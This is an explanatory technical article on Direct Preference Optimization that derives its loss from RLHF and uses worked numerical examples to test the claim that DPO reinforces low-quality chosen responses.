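# Do direct alignment methods that ignore absolute reward scores favour low-quality chosen responses?

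## How preference pairs train a model, with and without a reward model

Direct alignment methods train a language model on preference data (judgements about which of two responses is better) without building a separate model to score responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, DPO. Developers apply them late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has then been trained to imitate example responses to prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

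Each training example is a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked better (the chosen response) and one marked worse (the rejected response). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method, uses these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher.

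Critics argue that DPO reinforces a poor response as readily as a good one, as long as each was preferred to something worse. The weak form of this claim is that DPO does not distinguish good chosen responses from bad ones, and the strong form is that the trained model comes to produce bad ones. The formulas below are mostly relevant to the weak form. The strong form needs evidence about what trained models write.

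### From scores to pairs

Much research on DPO uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, so responses to the same prompt could differ widely in quality. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the ratings consistent, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 written criteria for each rating and put all four responses into one query. Judge scores are ratings like these, which a language model or reward model assigns when researchers build the data.

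DPO does not take numerical ratings as input, so Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), who trained an early chat model with DPO in *Zephyr*, had to convert UltraFeedback's ratings into pairs. They averaged the four ratings of each response, marked the response with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random, rather than always rejecting the worst response, because this made the comparisons more varied and difficult. This "binarized" UltraFeedback has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

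Suppose the responses to one prompt have average ratings of 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 2, and the responses to another have 2, 1.75, 1.5 and 1. Converting these ratings into preference pairs can produce a pair of 4.75 over 4.5 for the first prompt and 2 over 1.75 for the second. The finished dataset labels the responses in both pairs only as "chosen" and "rejected", so it keeps the order (which response is better) but loses the gap (how much better) and the level (how good each response is on a fixed scale).

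Even the order of the responses in a pair reflects how one judge weighted several criteria. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes re-scoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models matched the chosen-rejected labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, while a scorer trained to rate safety matched them on only 45.2%.

### The route through a reward model

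Getting scores back out of pairs takes an assumption about how quality relates to choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a reward r and sets the probability that response a beats response b to

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, rewards of 9 and 8 give the same probability as rewards of 2 and 1.

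A reward model often starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (winner and loser). Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. After training, the reward model can score a response on its own, including one that was not in any of the pairs.

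The language model's turn comes next. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives response y to some prompt x, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training (normally the SFT model). RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average reward of responses drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and the constant β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

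*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the standard algorithm for this step. PPO alternates between sampling from the current model and running several passes of optimisation over those samples. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move the model far in any one round.

On paper the objective has an exact solution:

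π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response y to the prompt. Writing r in terms of π_opt turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximises the objective.

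The best model is the reference model reweighted by reward. With β = 0.1, raising a response's reward by 0.1 multiplies its probability, relative to the alternatives, by about 2.7. RLHF uses reinforcement learning because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute.

### The route without one

Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

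r(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z(x).

The reward now depends on two probabilities that a language model can compute and one term that it cannot. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = [ β log( π_opt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) + β log Z(x) ] − [ β log( π_opt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) + β log Z(x) ].

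The term β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the model in training π standing in for the unknown π_opt, yields

DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ).

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward, written r̂(y) below. DPO is thus reward-model training in which the language model itself supplies the scores. The implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved from its starting point, not the response's quality. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, note that a pair may contain two good responses, two poor ones, or one of each, and that the label does not distinguish these cases.

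In theory, the cancelled term does not affect the result. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same π_opt, and that each family of such functions contains exactly one that can be written as an implicit reward. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes, among other things, that the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences and that the language model is flexible enough to represent π_opt. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the two methods may produce very different models if the Bradley-Terry assumption fails.

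The gradient shows what a training step does with one pair:

gradient of DPO loss = −β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) ].

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The term in brackets directs the step towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The sigmoid is a weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the implicit reward badly misorders the pair and close to 0 when it orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. β scales the whole step.

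The weight is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote long runs of the word "when".

### One pair worked through

Take a single pair, with invented probabilities and β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments.

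| Response | Reference probability | Probability in training | Log of the ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.110. The sigmoid of 0.110 is 0.527, so the loss is −log 0.527, or 0.640. At the start of training, both ratios were 1 and both implicit rewards were 0, so the loss was log 2, or 0.693. The model has therefore made some progress on this pair, and the weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.473. With β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same probabilities give a loss of 0.456.

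Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so software adds up the log probabilities of the tokens, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. It doesn't include GPT-4's ratings of the two responses, so ratings of 5 and 4 would give the same loss as ratings of 2 and 1. The weak form of the claim is based on this fact.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) divides DPO and its variants into pairwise and pointwise methods, and none of the versions it compares uses a judge score. Pairwise methods depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, which are computed from the model's own probabilities. They include DPO, IPO, which pulls the difference towards a fixed target, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and requires a fixed margin. Pointwise methods, such as NCA and APO-Zero,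 raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected response's score independently of the difference between them.

### Whose responses, and where DPO is used now

PPO trains on responses the model has just produced, which are called on-policy data. Responses from any other source are off-policy, as UltraFeedback's are for nearly every model trained on it. DPO can use either kind. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, so the data start out on-policy and become more off-policy as training changes the model.

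Online DPO generates new preference pairs as the model trains. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from Mistral AI, describes sampling two responses from the current model, having a reward model estimate which is better, and training on the result. The reward model's probability replaces the hard label, so a 55% preference changes the model less than a 95% one. The developers found that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than DPO on fixed pairs did. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same loop. Online DPO more or less keeps DPO's loss but brings back the separate reward model that direct methods were meant to remove, so it is better thought of as a hybrid.

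Recent model reports mostly describe using DPO alongside reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model family, lists SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the preference stage used about 200,000 pairs for the reasoning version and 260,000 for the instruction-following version. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that for some of these pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so the model that wrote a response determined its label. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs.

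Other developers put DPO at or near the end of training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem) before DPO. They then trained their 8-billion-parameter model on online pairs and their 70-billion-parameter model on both offline and online pairs. The Ministral 3 reasoning models also finish with online DPO after reinforcement learning, while the instruction-following models go straight from SFT to online DPO. The practice extends to image generation, where *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten technical reports and found that they had settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

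### AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate

Experiments on the strong form need a measure of the trained model's response quality, and many report AlpacaEval 2, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

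The raw win rate favours longer responses. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary responses fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate under the same two prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by human users, from 0.94 to 0.98.

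The win rate is measured against a fixed baseline, so it can show whether a model has become better or worse, which the DPO loss cannot. But the judge belongs to the same GPT-4 family that rated UltraFeedback, so a model trained on those ratings may improve its win rate partly by producing what that family's ratings tend to favour.

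## The argument that poor chosen responses are reinforced

The DPO gradient raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this can go wrong by lowering the probability of a good response that lost to a slightly better one, or by raising the probability of a poor response that beat a worse one.

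They consider losing a good response less serious than reinforcing a poor one. There are usually many good ways to answer a prompt, so making one less likely leaves the model plenty of others. But the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so they argue that any probability a poor response gains reduces the share of good ones.

An appendix adds a calculation. For a small training step, the change in a response's probability is roughly its current probability times the change in its log probability. Suppose that the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l) have about the same length and are nearly orthogonal, so that raising one log probability barely affects the other. The step then raises log π(y_w) by about as much as it lowers log π(y_l), which gives

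(rise in π(y_w)) / (fall in π(y_l)) ≈ π(y_w) / π(y_l).

If the chosen response is three times as probable as the rejected one, its probability changes three times as much. Morimura and colleagues say that the chosen response generally becomes more probable than the rejected one during training, so the quality of chosen responses matters more than that of rejected ones. They call their assumptions strong. The assumptions largely held in a small check on 120 pairs of responses, all from one prompt and one older model, GPT-2 large.

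Raising the probability of a poor chosen response does not necessarily make good responses less likely, even though probabilities add up to 1, because the increase can come from the even worse rejected response. In the earlier example, the chosen response gained probability, but the pair's combined probability fell from 30% to 25%. Even if both responses were poor, all other responses together gained 5 percentage points. For the argument to work, poor chosen responses must do harm in some other way, such as by teaching the model habits that it carries over to prompts it used to answer better.

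### Two small examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the claim more bluntly in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, writing that a model trained without the scores will "indiscriminately favor the low-quality chosen responses". They illustrate the problem with two invented datasets, each with one prompt and judge scores of up to 10.

| Preference pairs | Judge scores | Probabilities after optimal training |
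|---|---|---|
| A over B | A: 9, B: 8 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| A over C, B over C | A: 9, B: 1, C: 0 | A: 1 − a, B: a, C: 0 |

In the one-pair dataset, the model learns never to give response B, although B is nearly as good as A. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. A single comparison looks the same as a preference that always goes one way. Even if people would prefer A only 80% of the time, one comparison will often record a win for A, so the observed rate is 100%. The Bradley-Terry model can only predict such a preference with an infinite difference in reward, which drives B's probability to zero for any value of β.

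This example is a weaker objection to DPO than it looks. If RLHF used the scores 9 and 8 directly as rewards, with β = 0.1, its exact solution would multiply A's probability relative to B's by exp(10), or about 22,000. B's probability would therefore be close to zero under RLHF too, unless the reference model strongly favoured B.

Only the two-pair dataset concerns poor chosen responses. A and B each beat C, but no pair compares A with B, so a can take any value from 0 to 1. The model might always give the response that scored 9, always give the one that scored 1, or mix them in any proportion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn low-quality chosen responses. The example shows that the loss permits this, but it does not show what value a would take after training.

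Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, studied pairs that have no responses in common, with a model flexible enough to set each response's probability separately. They proved that DPO reaches its minimum loss whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen responses keep some probability, however little. The loss can therefore be at its minimum even when nearly all the probability goes to responses that appear in no pair.

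### Three separate complaints

Zhang and colleagues make three criticisms of DPO: it unlearns good rejected responses, it learns poor chosen ones, and it misses the very best responses because few pairs contain them. This section concerns the second. Evidence for the other two does not establish it, and a remedy for one may not address another.

Zhang and colleagues take the point about unlearning from the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes a large model from NVIDIA. Its developers saw that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, but DPO pushed them apart regardless. They therefore designed a loss that trains the difference in implicit rewards to match the difference in a reward model's scores. This loss ignores how high the scores are, so a pair scored 9 and 8 has the same target as a pair scored 2 and 1. A method can therefore fix unlearning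 and still treat poor chosen responses the same as good ones.

The NVIDIA developers also worried about poor chosen responses, and used their reward model to select pairs in which the chosen response was good. However, they had added a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which trains the model to imitate chosen responses directly and so would teach it poor ones even if DPO did not. Their precaution is therefore weak evidence that DPO alone reinforces poor chosen responses.

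*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that models seldom answer poor instructions well, so even the best of several sampled responses is unlikely to be good. DPO then gets little direct signal towards good responses. Throwing out the pairs with poor chosen responses would not solve this, since it adds no good responses.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues directly measured only the unlearning, by tracking the probability of rejected responses with high scores.

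### What "low-quality" means

"Low-quality" can mean that a response scores low on a fixed scale, that it is worse than the best response available for the prompt, or that it is worse than what the model already writes. Zhang and colleagues' response with a score of 1 is low-quality in the first sense. Morimura and colleagues' filter uses the third. The model being trained answers each prompt, and the filter drops the pair if a reward model scores the new response above the chosen one.

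The chosen response in a pair can be low-quality under one of these meanings but not another. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a chosen response worth 8 out of 10, a rejected response worth 6, and a model that usually writes responses worth 9. Suppose also that the best available response is worth 10, and that anything below 5 counts as low on the fixed scale.

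| Standard | Comparison | Is the chosen response low-quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | 8 against a threshold of 5 | No |
| Best available response | 8 against 10 | Yes |
| A model that usually writes 9s | 8 against 9 | Yes |
| A model that usually writes 6s | 8 against 6 | No |

Making the chosen response more likely may worsen a model whose responses usually score 9 but improve one whose responses usually score 6. On a very hard prompt, the best available response might score only 3. That is poor on the fixed scale, but training on it could still improve a model whose responses usually score 2. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that whether a response is desirable depends on the model being trained.

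D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on Chatbot Arena. Even if a chosen response was the best of the four collected for its prompt, it could be worse than what a newer model would write. But the 80% figure is based on the models' rankings, not the quality of individual responses, and a weaker model sometimes writes the better response.

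### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The DPO loss depends on which response won, and not on how good either response is.
2. Training therefore pushes good and poor chosen responses upwards alike.
3. Good and poor chosen responses therefore both become more probable.
4. The model therefore writes worse responses.
5. Training with an explicit reward model prevents this.

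Premises 1 and 2 make up the weak form of the claim, and the strong form adds premises 3 and 4. Premise 5 is a comparison with RLHF, and it could be false even if the strong form is true, because RLHF might have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues' phrase "indiscriminately favor" could express either form. "Indiscriminately" suggests that DPO treats all chosen responses alike, while "favor" suggests that the model ends up producing poor ones. Neither of their examples implies that DPO prefers a poor chosen response to a good one.

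The evidence for premise 1 is the DPO formula, which has no term for a judge score. The best evidence against the premise would be that information about quality reaches the loss indirectly. For example, if ten people judge the same two responses and split eight to two, the dataset contains both verdicts, and their proportions give some indication of the gap in quality.

Premise 2 is most secure at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight in the gradient, whatever its scores. The weights later diverge as the model learns to order some pairs more easily than others. If good chosen responses were consistently easier or harder to tell apart from the rejected responses paired with them, DPO would treat them differently from poor ones without using a score. A correlation between judge scores and gradient weights would count against premise 2, and the absence of one would support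 it.

Testing premise 3 requires measuring the probabilities of chosen responses during training, ideally with high-scoring and low-scoring responses tracked separately. A rise in both groups would support the premise. A fall would make the argument fail here, because a response that becomes less likely has not been reinforced in the ordinary sense. The loss allows such a fall. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the chosen and rejected responses may both lose probability even while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. The NVIDIA developers saw both probabilities drop consistently, even when the chosen responses were good.

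Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, share Zhang and colleagues' objection that DPO neglects the absolute size of rewards, but they argue that this can make chosen responses less likely rather than more. The two complaints cannot both be true of the same response at the same point in training.

Premise 4 is about what the trained model writes, and "worse" could mean two things. The premise would be most clearly supported if the model wrote worse responses after training on poor chosen responses than it did before. It would have milder support if the model improved, but by less than it would have with better chosen responses. Pan and colleagues report that the quality of chosen responses is the main influence on DPO's performance, which supports at least the milder version. However, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares DPO on 2,000 pairs of good responses with DPO on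 2,000 pairs of poor ones, and finds only small differences that do not consistently favour the good pairs.

A model's accuracy at ordering held-out pairs is not enough to test premise 4. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes a DPO run in which this accuracy kept improving as the model moved away from the reference model, while its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell.

Zhang and colleagues support premise 5 by arguing that PPO-style training samples responses from the model itself and uses their reward values directly, so a poor response should get a low reward even if it once beat something worse. But the reward model is usually trained on the same kind of pairs, with a loss that also depends only on differences. In the two-pair example, its training data would also lack a comparison between A and B. To score B far below A, it would have to generalise from other pairs or be trained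 on actual ratings.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest a different reason why RLHF might be more robust than DPO. When every recorded preference goes one way, the rewards that best fit the data are infinite, but real reward models learn finite ones, so the KL penalty can still keep the language model near the reference model. DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. If this explanation is right, RLHF is safer because it fits the preference pairs less closely, not because its reward model identifies good chosen responses.

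The most direct test of premise 5 would be to train models with DPO and RLHF on the same pairs, vary only the quality of the chosen responses, and see which method's performance drops more. Morimura and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. The RLHF run in *Ultra-DPO* is less direct evidence because the comparison did not vary the quality of the chosen responses. RLHF's win rate did not fall as DPO's did, but DPO had the higher win rate while both models were still close to the reference model.

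## What a preference pair can reveal, and what DPO learns from it

According to premises 1 and 2, the DPO loss depends only on which response won, so training pushes good and poor chosen responses upwards alike. Whether these premises hold depends on how much the pairs reveal about quality.

Let r(y₁) and r(y₂) be the true rewards of two responses to the same prompt, measured on a scale shared by all prompts. The order of the responses is the sign of r(y₁) − r(y₂), and the gap between them is its absolute value. Their levels are the rewards themselves.

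| Rewards | Order | Gap | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | First is better | 1 | Both high |
| 2 and 1 | First is better | 1 | Both low |
| 9 and 1 | First is better | 8 | One high, one low |

A single label records one judge's opinion of which response is better. All three rows of the table would usually produce the same label.

### No number of pairs fixes the level

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change the probability of any comparison between those responses. Preference labels, however many there are, fit the shifted rewards exactly as well as the original ones. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification of such models. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the labels also do not show whether the responses to one prompt are better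 than the responses to another. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, removes the ambiguity by convention, shifting the rewards for each prompt until the reference model's responses average zero. The average is then the same for prompts the model answers well and prompts it answers badly.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant does not affect the optimal model under the RLHF objective either. It multiplies both π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(c/β), which cancels. The level of the rewards would therefore make no difference to RLHF's optimal model even if the scores were perfect. This undermines the simplest version of the criticism, that DPO goes wrong because its training data don't record that a chosen response scored only 2 out of 10.

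What matters for the objective is how a response compares with the other responses to its prompt. The ratio π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z(x), which is greater than 1 when

r(y) > β log Z(x).

The right-hand side lies between the average reward of the reference model's responses and the highest reward among them. So a response that scores 2 should become more probable if the model's other responses score 1, and less probable if they score 9. A preference pair compares the chosen response with only one alternative, which may not be representative of the other responses the model could write.

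Viano and colleagues argue that a model should imitate both responses when both are good and forget both when both are poor. They think making one response more likely and the other less likely, as DPO and IPO do, is justified only when one is good and the other is poor. But the labels do not show which case applies. Even the exact gap, which their own algorithms use, would not distinguish two good responses from two poor ones.

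### Repeated judgements reveal the gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap determines how often the better response wins. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability p, then

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

A win rate of 80% corresponds to a gap of log 4, or 1.39. Eight wins in ten judgements give the same estimate, but with a rough 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.9. With 800 wins in 1,000 judgements, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 1.5.

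DPO uses this information if the dataset contains it. For a pair with eight labels one way and two the other, the average loss is

−0.8 · log σ(d) − 0.2 · log σ(−d),

where d is the difference in implicit reward. The minimum is where σ(d) = 0.8, so d is again 1.39. Premise 1 therefore needs a small correction: the loss depends on which response won and on how often it won.

The correction makes little difference for the datasets that concern critics. In the binarised version of UltraFeedback, the chosen response is always the one with the higher average rating, and each pair appears once. Repeating the conversion would produce the same label every time, whether the ratings differed by 0.25 or by 3. The size of the gap can be inferred from repeated judgements only if they are noisy, because the inference depends on how often they disagree.

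The method also assumes that scores can describe the preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that fitting a Bradley-Terry model may not recover the true preferences, and aims to identify when such a model can represent them. It cannot represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

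When the assumption holds, comparisons are very informative. Kang studies comparisons between responses sampled from the reference model and assumes that the learner can represent the true rewards. Only the true rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, then minimise the expected loss. Kang also shows that if the best response leads all others by some minimum margin, the expected reward lost by always picking the response with the highest fitted reward shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons n. Earlier bounds for recovering the whole distribution of responses shrink only in proportion to 1/n. Finding the best response is therefore much easier than measuring all the reward gaps, at least among responses that the reference model produces and judges compare.

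### Example A: one good and one poor chosen response

In Zhang and colleagues' two-pair dataset, responses A (score 9) and B (score 1) each beat response C (score 0) once. The DPO loss does not determine how the trained model divides its probability between A and B, but training still produces a particular split.

The simplest possible model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In this example, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.3 to C. Each step of gradient descent uses both pairs.

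For a single pair, the gradient raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount and doesn't change any others. Both pairs start with an implicit reward difference of 0 and therefore a weight of 0.5. The logits of A and B rise by equal amounts, so the two pairs' differences and weights stay equal, and the next step again raises A and B equally. C is rejected in both pairs, so its logit falls twice as fast as those of A and B rise.

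| Stage | A (score 9) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 5.5 |
| Logits changed by +1, +1 and −2 | 0.839 | 0.140 | 0.021 | 7.7 |
| Limit of training | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 7.9 |

Premise 2 holds exactly here, since DPO gives the good and the poor chosen response the same push at every step. Premise 3 also holds, because the probability of B, the poor response, rises from 10% to 14%. But premise 4 fails, because the average score goes up. A and B gain C's lost probability in proportion to what they already had, so A stays six times as likely as B.

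The outcome depends heavily on the reference model. If it had given A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.6, the trained model would produce B 86% of the time. The average score would still rise from 1.5 to 2.1, but the model would remain poor because DPO would have removed only the worst response and not B, the second worst.

What DPO learns also depends on how often each pair appears. Suppose the dataset contains B's win over C twice and A's win over C once. B's logit then rises twice as fast as A's at first, and it keeps gaining until both rise at the same rate. With β = 1, very long training doubles B's odds against A, from 1:6 to 1:3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making B about 170 times as probable as A. So DPO can make a poor chosen response more probable than a good one because the poor one has more recorded wins. Real datasets rarely contain exact duplicates of long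 responses, but certain kinds of response may win repeatedly.

### The same three responses with many labels

Suppose many judges compare the three responses and choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for scores of 9, 1 and 0. A beats C 99.99% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the best-fitting DPO model gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e⁹, e¹ and e⁰, or about 0.9995, 0.0003 and 0.0001.

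The good response now has nearly all the probability, although DPO still has no access to the scores. This doesn't require a direct comparison between A and B. The comparisons with C put A 9 points ahead of C and B 1 point ahead, so A is 8 points ahead of B. The original dataset can't reveal this gap because A and B both beat C every time.

Measuring a large gap takes many labels. C beats A only about once in 8,100 comparisons, and until that happens, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. The guarantees that Viano and colleagues cite for methods that learn from rankings alone worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The order of A and B becomes clear much sooner, because B loses to C about 27 times in the first 100 comparisons. At that point, the fitted model overstates A's advantage but correctly ranks A first.

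According to Pan and colleagues, a training step raises a response's log ratio if the response's average win rate in the data is higher than the win rate that the current model's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the average win rate is lower. At the start of training, the implicit rewards are all 0, so every predicted win rate is 50%. If B meets only C, B's win rate is 73%, so training at first pushes B up. If B meets A and C equally often, B's win rate is about 37%, so training pushes B down from the first step. DPO therefore pushes a poor response down if the data include enough comparisons that it loses.

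### When every label agrees

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem with one-sided labels to the logarithm that converts win rates into rewards. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the reward gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Near-certain preferences therefore have a very large effect, and a preference of 100% overrides the KL penalty, however strong it is.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" reports a small experiment on three responses, with one preference label for each pair. The first response beat both of the others, and the second beat the third. The experiment trained a model with three logits for 18,000 steps, with ten runs for each setting. DPO always converged on giving the first response all the probability, at every value of β tested. IPO, the method the paper proposes instead, stayed close to the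 reference model when β was large.

If there are two responses, the reference model is uniform and one response is always preferred, IPO gives that response a probability of σ(1/(2β)) instead of 1. This is 62% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1.

This criticism concerns how DPO treats the gap, but IPO is no better at detecting a poor chosen response. For each pair, IPO's loss is lowest when the chosen response's log ratio exceeds the rejected response's by 1/(2β). In example A with β = 1, this gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.11 and 0.21. C keeps a fair share of the probability, but the odds between A and B are still 6:1. IPO applies the same target to both pairs, whatever their scores.

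### Example B: the good response is missing from the data

In example A, the dataset contained the good response and marked it as chosen. A more worrying case is a prompt that the model already answers well but for which the dataset contains only worse answers. In this example, the reference model gives a good response a probability of 0.5, a poor response 0.1 and an even worse one 0.4, and their scores are 9, 1 and 0. The dataset has one pair, in which the poor response is preferred to the worse one.

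Training raises the poor response's logit and lowers the worse one's by the same amount, t. The good response's logit stays where it was.

| Change in logits (t) | Good, unseen | Poor, chosen | Worse, rejected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.6 |
| 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 5.2 |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.3 |

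At first the good response becomes more probable, because the worse response loses more probability than the poor one gains. Once the worse response has little probability left, any further gain for the poor response comes from the good one. The poor response becomes more probable than the good one at t = 1.61, and with enough training it has nearly all the probability. All four premises about DPO hold in this example, and the trained model is worse than the reference model.

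The decline can happen without an extreme amount of training. With β = 0.1, a change of 2 in each logit makes the implicit reward difference only 0.4. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513, but the gradient weight is still 0.40, so the push on the poor response is nearly as strong as at the start.

With perfect scores and β = 1, RLHF would give the good response a probability above 0.999. DPO moves in the wrong direction here because the pair contains no comparison with the response the model should keep.

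A better outcome would give the same loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the poor and worse responses, which is 4 when t = 2. Lowering the worse response's logit by 4 and leaving the other two alone produces the same difference. The probabilities would then be 0.82 for the good response, 0.16 for the poor one and 0.01 for the worse one, and the average score would be 7.6 instead of 4.1. Gradient descent reaches the lower-scoring solution because each step raises the poor response's logit by as much as it lowers the worse one's.

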